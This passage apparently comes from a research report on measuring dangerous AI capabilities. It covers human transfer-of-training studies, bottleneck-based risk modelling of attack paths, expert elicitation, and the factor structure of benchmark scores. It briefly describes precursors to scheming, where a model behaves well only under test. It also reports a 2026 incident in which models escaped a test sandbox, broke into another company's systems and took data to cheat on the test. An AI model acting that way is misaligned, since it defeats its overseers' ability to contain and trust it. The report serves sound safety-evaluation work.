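| Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Restricting the analysis to studies with active control groups reduces near transfer by a fifth and far transfer by two-thirds. After both corrections, near transfer is still equivalent to about three points on an IQ scale, and far transfer is zero.

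The estimate was exactly zero partly because Sala and colleagues generally used the estimate closest to zero where the statistics gave no clear sign of an effect. This made little difference. When they pooled all the individual far-transfer studies with active control groups, without correcting for publication bias, the average was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. The top of that range is about one IQ point.

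Early studies had reported much larger effects. The typical study had about 20 people per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.9 standard deviations (13 or 14 IQ points). Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations as reliably would take about 175 people per group, which almost no study had.

The benefit of Cogmed, a commercial programme that usually consists of 25 sessions over five weeks, fades as tasks become less like the training exercises. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) pooled 50 studies with 3,059 participants. As the theory of identical elements predicts, gains were largest on memory tests that resembled the exercises, smaller on other memory tests, and close to zero in attention, intelligence, language and mathematics.

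In people who haven't trained for the tests, working memory correlates strongly with reasoning, so a memory test is a decent guide to reasoning ability. But training raises memory scores without improving reasoning. Sala and colleagues think trainees mostly learn how to do memory tests. AI benchmark scores could become misleading in the same way, since developers have strong commercial reasons to train models for the well-known benchmarks.

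Barnett and Ceci called it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. A group of 48 cognitive-training researchers later argued, in 2019, that each kind of training is different and should have its own pattern of effects. Gobet and Sala reply that this claim can be tested and that it failed, because the results of far-transfer studies vary no more than would be expected by chance.

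They illustrate the point with a table of 30 correlations between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, which range from −0.10 to 0.56. A computer drew all 30 at random from a population in which the correlation was 0.33, yet readers easily find patterns in the table, such as stronger correlations in large organizations.

Gobet and Sala have the stronger argument about existing brain-training programmes, but this doesn't show that far transfer never happens. The studies in the second-order meta-analysis tested people right after training, using cognitive or academic tests, so they covered only a small part of the range of transfer that Barnett and Ceci had described.

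### Shared rules and the effect of schooling

Mark Singley and John Anderson gave a more constructive reply in 1989. They accepted that transfer depends on identical elements, but argued that these can be more abstract than the letters and column widths in Thorndike and Woodworth's experiment. They described the elements as rules of the form "if this is the goal and this is the situation, do that". Much of their evidence came from people learning to use text editors. People who had mastered one editor learned the next much faster, even if its commands were different, because they could use the same rules to decide what to change and in what order.

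Two tasks can therefore look different and still share most of what a learner needs. Researchers can list the rules for using a text editor and count how many a second program shares. Nobody can yet do this for a large AI model, because its developers don't have a list of the rules it has learned. So the theory explains transfer well after the fact, but it helps testers little in predicting what a new model can do.

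Schooling is a bigger challenge to the view that skills are specific, because it seems to raise intelligence scores. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points, depending on the type of study. Some of those studies used changes in the school-leaving age that forced some children to stay longer than others born slightly earlier, so it is hard to attribute the whole gain to cleverer children choosing to stay on.

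Sala and colleagues call the effect of schooling modest but consistent, and reason that if years of school do so little, a few weeks of training can hardly do more. "Modest" seems to slightly understate a gain of up to five IQ points per year of school. But a higher IQ score need not mean more general ability. An IQ test combines several smaller tests, and in 2015 Ritchie and two colleagues found that education's benefits looked more like separate gains on some of those tests than like a rise in a common factor. School may raise IQ scores by teaching many specific things, enough of which help on the test.

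### Why an exam reveals more about a person than about a model

Examiners can rely on short tests because the people who take them have a lot in common. Someone who passes a medical exam has usually spent years in lectures, laboratories and hospital wards. The exam might never check whether the candidate can find a vein or tell that a patient is frightened, but nearly everyone who knows the answers has learned these skills in training. An AI model can learn the answers from text without learning any of these other skills.

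The same exam can be a valid measure for one population and a misleading one for another. Chess is the classic example. IBM's Deep Blue beat a grandmaster in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess, although many people had expected that a computer would need broad intelligence to win at that level.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the first ARC-AGI puzzles, turned this into a general argument in 2019. He distinguished skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skill at new tasks. He measured efficiency by how much a system achieves relative to its built-in knowledge and experience, with more credit for tasks that differ a lot from that experience. Suppose two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and both reach 80% on a task, one after a hundred examples and the other after ten million. They have the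 same skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent. He argued that with enough training data, developers can raise the score on almost any fixed test, and that the score then reflects the amount of data more than the system's ability to cope with something new.

Chollet's definition also bears on what transfer experiments should measure. Most check whether practice on one task immediately makes people better at another. Practice might instead help them learn the new task faster, which an immediate test would miss. This may partly explain the disagreement described in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, in which some researchers find hardly any evidence of transfer while others think it is everywhere.

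The distinction matters for decisions about danger mainly when testers reason about things they haven't tested. If a model can already help someone carry out an attack, it makes no difference whether it learned that skill from training data or worked it out itself. To predict what the model could do after a few examples or a little extra training, testers need to know how fast it learns, and a high score on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence of that.

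### A case from 2026

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten AI models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, the player opens closed boxes to find a hidden token. Each time the player finds it, the token moves to a box that hasn't held it before. A good player avoids opening boxes that must be empty. Scores run from 0 to 1 and fall with each avoidable mistake.

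For people, the hard part is remembering which boxes they have opened. A group of 11 volunteers averaged 0.88 on the harder version with pictures alone, and were nearly perfect when they also had a record of earlier moves. The models always had the complete record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 with pictures to 0.989 when the researchers added text, although the text added no new information.

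In another of the tests, Raven's matrices, test-takers find the missing piece of a pattern. People get about 81% right when the patterns are pictures, but in a small pilot they got about 44% right when the patterns were strings of symbols. The models generally did better with symbols. The answer format also affected scores. On the symbol puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% when choosing from a list and 38.5% when writing its own answer, whereas GPT-5 did somewhat better without the list.

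People's scores are therefore a bad guide to which tasks will be difficult for a model. Several of these models solved the symbol puzzles but did much worse on the picture versions, which people find easier, so a tester who reasonably assumed that success on the first meant success on the second would have been wrong. The pattern also fits the table of dimensions, since changing only the modality reduced near-perfect performance to mediocre.

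The study's groups of volunteers were very small, and Haznitrama and colleagues restricted how long the models could reason at each turn in the box test, which may have lowered the models' scores. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may not have these particular weaknesses. Haznitrama and colleagues also analyzed 156 models and found a general factor across ten ordinary benchmarks, and scores on the new tests correlated positively with those benchmarks, so the study does not refute the idea of a general ability. Models can differ from one another mostly along one dimension and still have strengths and weaknesses that no person has.

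### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The training studies are a weaker argument about AI than they first appear. Faloon practised one task, and Cogmed's users do a handful of exercises for five weeks. Developers train a large language model on text about nearly every subject people write about, and then on many kinds of tasks. With that much material, almost any new task will share something with what the model has already learned. The theory of identical elements therefore predicts broad gains for the model, although it predicts narrow ones for someone marking words on a page. Schooling is a closer comparison than brain training, and it raises scores on a range of tests. In any case, researchers can test directly whether training a model on one kind of task improves its performance on others.

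Far transfer may fail in people partly because a training programme does not give them a bigger brain. AI developers often enlarge both the network and its training data when they make a new model, which could improve all of its skills at once without any transfer between tasks.

The specific view still supports a more careful prediction, that a model should be weak at tasks for which its training material is thin or in the wrong form. These may not be the tasks that people find hard. Laboratory work is a plausible example, because much of what experienced scientists know about handling materials is never written down. A model could be excellent at biology exam questions and still give poor advice about a flask that looks slightly cloudy.

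Testing each skill separately also raises the question of what counts as one skill. In the same series of experiments as the word-marking exercise, people judged the area of paper shapes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. With only ten judgments of each area, that gap could be luck, but there were more such jumps than chance would easily explain. If judging an area of 41 and judging an area of 42 really were separate skills, no set of tests could cover every skill.

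Testers can start from the dangerous task and change one feature at a time, for instance by replacing text with photographs or removing the list of answers. If the score hardly moves, they can treat the two versions as one skill, and if it drops, they need to test both. With two settings for each of Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions, a single task would have 512 versions, which is too many to test, so testers have to decide which differences matter for the harm they are worried about.

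## The view that danger depends on particular steps

A would-be attacker may be unable to carry out an attack because they lack just one of the things it requires. A model's average score over many tasks can hide whether it supplies that missing thing, and a long list of the model's skills doesn't show which of them the attacker lacks. Some testers therefore start with a particular harm and a particular actor, list the steps the actor would have to take to cause that harm, and ask which ones the actor cannot yet complete. A model that only helps with steps the actor already found easy adds little danger, however much its scores rise.

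### Breaking a path into steps

The approach comes from nuclear engineering. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, its first large-scale use was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which relied on fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to its causes, joining them with AND if all must occur and with OR if any one is enough. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a loss of coolant, and branches each time a safety system works or doesn't. Once engineers assign a probability to each branch, they can calculate the chance of an accident.

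The study also showed that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, by SaferAI, a non-profit that builds risk models for AI. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later developed from such minor events.

For cyberattacks, researchers can take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or gaining higher permissions. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, included an objective as a step only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. They split a step into methods where AI might help with one method more than another, and left it whole if attackers nearly always succeed at it. They did not map every route through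 a particular network because data at that level are sparse and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers.

Some actors start closer to being able to cause a given harm than others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares an actor's resources to a ladder that has to reach a gate, the point at which the harm becomes feasible. A state already has much of the ladder, in the form of money, staff, laboratories and materials, while a novice has very little. AI can add rungs such as technical advice or working code. It can explain uranium enrichment to anyone, but it doesn't supply centrifuges or fissile material, so it may bring a state with a nuclear industry closer to a weapon and leave a novice about as far away as before.

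On most paths to harm, no amount of advice makes up for a missing material. The ladder comparison can mislead here, because any extra rung makes a ladder taller.

### Finding the bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a step that limits the whole path because an actor cannot complete it without help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes testing for bottlenecks as one of several kinds of assessment that large AI developers use. Experts in the field study past cases and identify the technical, knowledge or practical barriers that an AI system would have to overcome. Testers then choose a proxy task for each barrier. If the experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from making a biological weapon, the testers check whether the model can help novices complete laboratory procedures. The tasks depend on the path, since helping someone build a weapon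 takes different skills from helping someone steal one.

Testers also have to decide what score would mean that the barrier is gone, and they often use the performance of human specialists as the threshold. If a novice with the model still does much worse than someone with a doctorate in virology, they treat the barrier as still in place. This assumes that the risk becomes serious only near expert level, which is doubtful for any step that people can repeat. Someone who succeeds half as often as an expert needs only twice as many attempts on average.

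Test conditions should also match the actor. To assess the risk from a well-funded attacker, developers test a version of the model with its refusals reduced, because such an attacker could probably remove them. For an amateur, common jailbreaks may be realistic enough. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests treating results as valid for only a limited time, because better tools may appear a few months after a model's release.

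If the experts are right that a step is necessary, a model that cannot help with it does not make that path to harm possible, however well it scores on other tasks. When a model can get past every bottleneck the experts have identified, developers may add safeguards as a precaution or run a more realistic test.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a way to assess cyberattack risk by identifying the most critical steps in an attack and measuring how much AI reduces the cost of carrying them out. A model could increase the harm by making each attempt cheaper, even if an expert attacker's success rate stayed the same, so measuring success rates alone is not enough.

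A related idea can apply when the model itself is the actor. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes listing the smaller skills a model would need before it could have a more dangerous capability. Its example is scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. A model that cannot tell a test from ordinary use cannot choose to behave well only during tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, would arrange these "but for" skills in zones that lead from basic abilities to an unacceptable risk. Developers would tell government institutes about a new precursor before releasing the model, and could add safeguards at each zone instead of waiting for the last one.

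The zones give an early warning only if models acquire skills in roughly the expected order. They may not always do so, since some models solved Raven's matrices presented as symbols but struggled with the picture versions.

### The arithmetic of chained steps

If an actor has to complete every step, the chance of completing the path is the product of the chances at each step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that this holds whether or not the steps are independent, provided that each figure is the success rate among those who have completed all the earlier steps. Testers often measure each step separately, and anyone who multiplies those results is assuming that the steps are independent.

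The table shows how much that assumption matters for a path of ten steps.

| Success rate on each step | Independent steps, one try | Perfectly correlated steps, one try | Independent steps, three tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 80% | 92% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 95% | 60% | 95% | 99.9% |

If an attack requires ten independent steps, with one try at each, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises the chance of completing the attack from about 11% to about 60%. Modest gains on narrow tasks can therefore turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually works.

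Correlation between steps removes most of this effect. Imagine 100 attackers, each with a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps. If the steps are independent, about a tenth of the remaining attackers fail at each step, and about 35 finish. If success is perfectly correlated, the same ten attackers fail at every step and the other 90 finish. Real attacks presumably fall in between. The more success at every step depends on one general ability, the closer they will be to the correlated case.

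The figures for three tries assume that the attacker notices each failure at once and that each try is independent. On some paths, an early mistake shows only at the end, so the attacker has to start again from the beginning. Three runs of the whole path at 35% each give a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 99% when the attacker can repeat single steps. A model that can spot mistakes early may therefore help an attacker more than one that makes slightly fewer mistakes.

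An attack can also look nearly impossible merely because someone has divided it into many steps. Dividing it more finely should not change the chance of completing it, so if someone splits a 90% step into two equal parts, each part should get about 95%. People who instead assign 90% to every step they can think of will get 59% for five steps, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty.

Bottlenecks show up most clearly when the steps differ in difficulty. Suppose an actor succeeds 95% of the time at each of nine steps and 5% of the time at the tenth. The average success rate is 86%, but the chance of completing the path is only about 3%. One model makes the nine easy steps certain, and another only raises the hard step to 50%. The chance of completing the path becomes 5% with the first model and 32% with the second, but both bring the average to 90.5%, so anyone who saw only the average would rate them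 as equally dangerous.

A weakness in one skill matters less when another skill can replace it. Suppose an attacker can try two ways into a network, each of which works 40% of the time. If they fail independently, at least one works 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). If the attack required both, it would succeed 16% of the time. A model that raises one route's success rate to 80% raises these figures to 88% and 32%. So when either route is enough, a model can make entry likely even if it is useless at one of them. Murray and colleagues also allow for attackers who could use any of several methods but can try only one. Such an attacker's chance of success is the success rate of the method they choose.

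Consecutive steps can also partly compensate for one another. Good preparation makes later steps easier, and a small early mistake may make them harder without ending the attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models, which count every step as either a success or a failure, miss this.

### How a list of bottlenecks can go wrong

Experts may pick the wrong step. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of inventing new biological threats, which experts regard as a bottleneck. A model could fail every test of invention and still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. Testing several steps gives some protection. If experts are 80% sure that each of three steps is necessary, and the model can't help with any of them, the chance that none was necessary is less than 1%, as long as the experts' errors are independent. But experts with the same training may well make the same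 mistakes. If they are either right about all three steps or wrong about all three, the chance is still 20%. Trials in which novices attempt real laboratory work with and without a model are a more direct check on whether the experts chose well.

A model may also find a path that nobody listed. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that fault trees suit systems such as power grids, because engineers can break such a system into parts and combine the parts' failure rates, but that an AI system can generate new ways to fail. An incident in July 2026 fits this argument. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test in an isolated environment when they escaped through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the test.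 A list of the steps needed to solve the test's problems would not have included that route.

Wisakanto and colleagues address this problem by searching both forward from what a system can do and backward from possible harms. They also estimate risks in broad bands, such as factors of ten, instead of giving exact probabilities. As a further safeguard, evaluators can let the model choose its own route through a simulated environment. None of these methods guarantees a complete list of paths to harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from one path, but a claim about the overall risk requires examining the alternatives.

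Attackers can also fill gaps by hiring a specialist, buying a missing tool, or using one model for ideas and another for the details. Some criminals specialize in breaking into networks and selling the access to others. Testing one model in isolation can miss such combinations. But if attackers can already buy what they need for a step, a model that helps them with it adds little except perhaps a lower price. The list of bottlenecks should therefore cover only what the actor cannot readily get elsewhere.

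The hardest case for this view is a path made up of many moderately difficult steps. If an actor has an 80% chance of success on each of ten steps, no step is a bottleneck in the ordinary sense. Yet a model that raises each chance to 95% increases the chance of completing the path from 11% to 60%. Testers who look only for a step that has gone from impossible to possible would miss this increase. A general score might detect it, because it measures broad improvement. In such cases, testers need to measure success across the whole path. Bottleneck tests are more useful when one or two steps are far harder than the rest, especially when the obstacle is physical and better answers on a screen cannot remove it.

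### Turning scores into probabilities

The European Union's Code of Practice for developers of the most advanced models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. But Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on what counts as state of the art. One approach is to ask experts what a benchmark score implies about a step in an attack.

SaferAI first tried this with a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group would successfully create and deploy malicious software. The experts started from 25% without AI. They then gave a new estimate for each of five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, assuming that puzzle was the hardest one a model could solve. Their answers implied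 a success rate of 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the most difficult puzzles.

Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the questions. The discussion was more informative than the averages. One of the two groups of experts concluded that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited technical skills. The other thought that isolated puzzles showed little about real attacks, which involve many messy, interdependent problems. The groups disagreed about what success on the puzzles predicts, so measuring the model more precisely would not have settled the matter. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't help and recommended tests closer to the real step, such as uplift studies.

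The difficulty of the puzzles was also hard to judge. Cybench ranks puzzles by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. One expert estimated the criminals' success rate at 45% with a model that could solve a 42-minute puzzle, but at 40% with one that could solve a 123-minute puzzle, which seemed more tedious and less creative.

In the larger study that used the MITRE catalogue, SaferAI's researchers modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each one, they multiplied together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Besides Cybench, they used BountyBench, a set of tasks based on real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Nine experts estimated how AI would change a ransomware attack on a small business. Each made 50 estimates, and the exercise took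 eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked a language model to answer as five different security experts.

Expected damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. The apparent decreases in the other two are weak evidence that AI would reduce harm. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which artificially lowered the averages.

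The researchers could compare simulated experts with human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of how much AI would increase total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten.

Multiplying estimates can easily produce differences that large. If the true success rate is 80% on each of ten steps and experts say 88%, they will estimate a 28% chance of completing the whole path instead of 11%. If they overestimate each of the four quantities in the damage formula by a factor of two, the total will be 16 times too high. Independent errors partly cancel, but a shared misjudgment about what success on hacking puzzles proves would push many of the estimates in the same direction.

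The models can still show where experts expect the bottlenecks to move. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* uses the logarithm of each step's success rate to calculate how much that step contributes to the improbability of a successful attack. The hard step in the earlier example, with its 5% success rate, accounts for 87% of the total. In the ransomware scenario, gaining higher permissions was a bigger obstacle than moving through the network for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers with the AI of late 2025. A test designed around gaining permissions would therefore have missed the larger of the two obstacles.

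SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real incidents, and advises against basing decisions on the numbers. It also built the models on the assumption that defences stay the same. A critic discussing the post argued that it would be better to describe a model to experts and ask them directly how much damage to expect. Experts might allow for effects that the formula leaves out, such as more people launching attacks once attacks become profitable, or companies improving their defences after heavy losses. The critic added that agreement on narrow questions can hide deep disagreement about how to combine the answers.

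SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, that broad ones may lead them to imagine different scenarios, and that a single total would not show which step to defend. It cited older research in which breaking a question down improved people's estimates, but acknowledged that this might not apply to its own models. It hopes to compare the results of both methods. Until it does, there is little reason to trust a detailed model's total more than a direct estimate, although the detailed model makes it much easier to see why two experts disagree.

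GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026, considers a particular capability that would help attackers create worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer. When experts assumed that this capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold. The sample was small and the evidence fragmentary, but the result gives developers a reason to test for that capability in particular. For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tried a calculation like SaferAI's and found the available evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold.

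## Do scores on different tests still move together among models of the same age?

If one general ability lies behind most scores, a model that beats its contemporaries on one test should usually beat them on others too, and less often if skills are specific. The comparison has to be with contemporaries because nearly all scores rise from year to year, which makes even tests of unrelated skills correlate strongly across models released over several years. When researchers adjust for this trend, the correlations between ordinary benchmarks weaken but don't disappear. Hardly anyone has published the data needed to check whether the same is true for tests of dangerous capabilities.

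### How steady progress can look like a general ability

Here are invented scores for nine models, three from each year.

| Year | Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 20 | 35 |
| 2024 | 2 | 30 | 20 |
| 2024 | 3 | 40 | 35 |
| 2025 | 4 | 40 | 45 |
| 2025 | 5 | 50 | 60 |
| 2025 | 6 | 60 | 45 |
| 2026 | 7 | 60 | 75 |
| 2026 | 8 | 70 | 60 |
| 2026 | 9 | 80 | 75 |

Among models from the same year, the correlation between the two tests is exactly zero. Across all nine models it is 0.82, and test A explains 67% of the variance in test B, but only because the average score on each test rises by 20 points a year. The year alone explains 84% of the variance in test B, and once the year is known, test A does not improve the prediction. Someone who saw only the figures for all nine models might well infer a general ability behind both tests.

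The correlation would still help a tester tell a typical 2026 model from a typical 2024 one, but not decide which of this year's models needs a closer look.

Real models show a strong trend of this kind. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu estimated the overall capability of 757 models and found a rank correlation of 0.88 between these estimates and the models' release dates. (A rank correlation compares the models' order instead of their exact scores.) The estimates also agreed closely with Epoch AI's index, but Zhu adds that almost any competent measure would.

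Model size can mislead in the same way. Larger models do better on most tests, so scores will correlate in any collection that includes both tiny and huge models.

Researchers can adjust for a model's release date or size by predicting each score from it, subtracting the prediction, and correlating what is left. In the invented example, subtracting each year's average leaves a correlation of zero. But if newer models score higher because they have more general ability, the adjustment also removes some of the effect of that ability. An adjusted correlation therefore shows only whether a model that is good for its age on one test also tends to be good for its age on another.

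### The early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. The researchers interpreted these factors as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so differences in age and size could have produced much of the correlation. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, which is unsurprising with only 29 language models.

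Instruction-tuned models, which had extra training in following instructions, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). This pattern is harder to explain by progress alone. If a single ability determined all the scores, a change in training would move them all in the same direction.

A year later, Ilić and Gignac had far more data. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates, and kept 591 with scores on 12 tests. The average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, more than is usual in people. Half the models had been on the leaderboard for less than five months, so differences in age were probably smaller than in the 2023 study. But submission dates are only a rough guide to age, since anyone can upload a new variant of an old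 model. The models still varied a great deal in size, which correlated with the general factor at 0.54. Some of the tests were also nearly redundant, with three sets of knowledge questions correlating with one another at 0.98 or 0.99.

### Removing size and release date

Kearns adjusted for model size directly, using 4,395 open models and 19 groups of questions from a reasoning benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the group. After the adjustment, the average rank correlation between groups fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negatively correlated. If these behave like ordinary correlations, scores on one group typically explained 41% of the variance in scores on another before the adjustment and 23% after it.

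These results only partly support Kearns's view that the general factor is a stand-in for size. A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial, and size explained less than half the variance in the dominant factor. Kearns also used the results of weaker models to predict how the best-scoring fifth of models would do on each group of questions. On average, forecasts that used the other test scores had less than half the squared error of forecasts that used size alone, so the scores must share something besides size.

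The dominant factor depended on the scale. With raw scores, it accounted for 72% of the common variance (the variance that the tests share). When Kearns stretched the scale so that differences near the top and bottom counted for more, the largest factor accounted for only 41%, whether or not the analysis corrected for size. A similar stretch in Zhu's data had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. The studies define their factors somewhat differently, but the share can move so far in either direction that it is a poor basis for comparing them.

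Krakauer provides the simplest check for release date. Among 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, subtracting the trend over time lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. The first principal component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. The sample is small, but most of the correlation in it was unrelated to the models' age.

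Krakauer's comparison of periods, however, seems to show that scores moved together less over time. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the first period to 80% among the seven models in the middle period, and then to 64% in the last. Krakauer attributes the decline to models beginning to specialize, especially once reasoning models arrived.

Part of the fall from 92% to 80% could simply reflect the shorter period, which leaves less room for progress. Tests also stop distinguishing between models once the best ones approach full marks, which weakens correlations. The 64% figure means very little, because with four models and four tests, random scores would typically give a first component of about 60%. Four models could also give a low figure by chance even when the general factor is strong.

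*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how misleading such small samples can be. Two measures of how safely AI agents behave had a rank correlation of −0.64 among the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models.

### Two tests on a 2026 leaderboard

The most thorough analysis of recent models is Zhu's study of a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, using data captured on 6 July 2026. It covers 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu fixed four hypotheses before capturing the data and reported the two that failed.

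Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. This is evidence against a lasting break-up of the general factor, because most models on the leaderboard came out long after the reasoning models in Krakauer's last period.

Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or tasks with many steps. In GDPval, for example, judges compare models' work on professional tasks, and in τ³-Banking a model must carry out banking procedures correctly. These tasks resemble the dangerous ones that worry testers more than exam questions do. Zhu checked in two ways whether the four economic benchmarks measure anything different from the other eight.

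Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could account for the correlations between tests. Because even random scores correlate slightly by chance, Zhu kept a factor only if it captured more variance than would be expected from random data of the same size. A factor's eigenvalue measures the variance it captures in units of one test, so the eigenvalues for 12 tests add up to 12. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, above its cut-off of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its cut-off of 1.57. By this rule, there is one factor.

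Zhu extracted three factors rather than one to measure how dominant the first was, because a single factor accounts for all the common variance by definition. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance before adjustment for release date and 59.6% after. The 95% interval for this drop of 14.9 percentage points runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop and with a drop more than twice as large.

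These shares are also fragile. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, 89 of the 96 complete cases remained. The first factor's share rose to 90.2%, and the drop after adjustment rose to 24.1 points. An estimate that changes by 16 points when seven rows are removed is imprecise. The number of factors did not change, since the rule kept exactly one both before and after adjustment for date. If the general factor reflected only shared progress, its share should have collapsed after the adjustment.

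The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks depended mainly on the same one, but so did a hard programming test and a test of broad knowledge. The factors were also closely related, with two of the three pairs correlating at about 0.7. These results only weakly suggest a separate ability for practical work.

Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict models' scores on it from their scores on the other 11. The 96 configurations were in five groups. Zhu used a statistical method to estimate from four groups how the hidden benchmark related to the others, then predicted the fifth group's scores on it. Zhu repeated this until every group had been predicted. For each kind of information, the table shows the results of the method that worked best.

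| Information used | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale only | 46% |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 81% |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 80% |

The gap between 46% and 77% is the most direct evidence about models of the same age. Timing and scale leave 54% of the variance unexplained, while the average of the other benchmarks leaves 23%, so the average accounts for more than half of what timing and scale cannot explain. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.75 among models of the same age and scale. That correlation is a little higher than Krakauer's adjusted figure of 0.71, as expected when the predictor is an average of many tests instead of one.

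The improvement from 77% to 81% is small but probably not due to chance. With each benchmark's variance scaled to 1, the three factors lowered the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The gain was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks. The other eight benchmarks gained slightly more on average, so using several factors helps to predict scores in general, not only on economic benchmarks.

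### Why the two tests disagree

The structural test found one factor, yet several factors predicted scores better than one index did. Both results can be right, because a dimension that doesn't capture more variance than chance would produce isn't counted as a factor but can still improve a forecast if it consistently reduces the error.

Suppose general ability accounts for 80% of the variance in each of 12 tests, and a contrast between exams and practical work accounts for another 5%. The contrast would have an eigenvalue of 0.75, so the structural test would not count it as a second factor. But a forecast that included the contrast could reduce the unexplained variance from 20% to 15%. More data would not change the structural test's result, because the cut-off for a second factor falls towards 1 as the sample grows but never goes much below it.

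Finding that a set of benchmarks "has one factor" is therefore not enough to show that one number contains all the useful information. Zhu recommends reporting both tests for any new benchmark.

The predictive result also depends on the statistical method. The figures for the average and the three factors come from ridge regression, which predicts a score from a weighted sum of its inputs and discourages large weights. Another linear method gave almost the same gain. With two methods based on decision trees, switching from the average to the three factors made the predictions worse. The squared error roughly doubled with a random forest and rose by about two-thirds with gradient boosting.

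A decision tree repeatedly splits the models into groups by whether an input is above or below a certain value, then predicts an average for each group. It can approximate a straight-line relationship only in steps. It needs many more steps with three inputs than with one, and it had fewer than 80 configurations to learn from in each round. A linear method can add the three factors together to approximate the overall average, then adjust the weights. The reversal therefore probably reflects the limits of decision trees in small samples more than the models' abilities. Still, Zhu had not chosen a method in advance, and the advantage is weaker evidence because it depends on the method.

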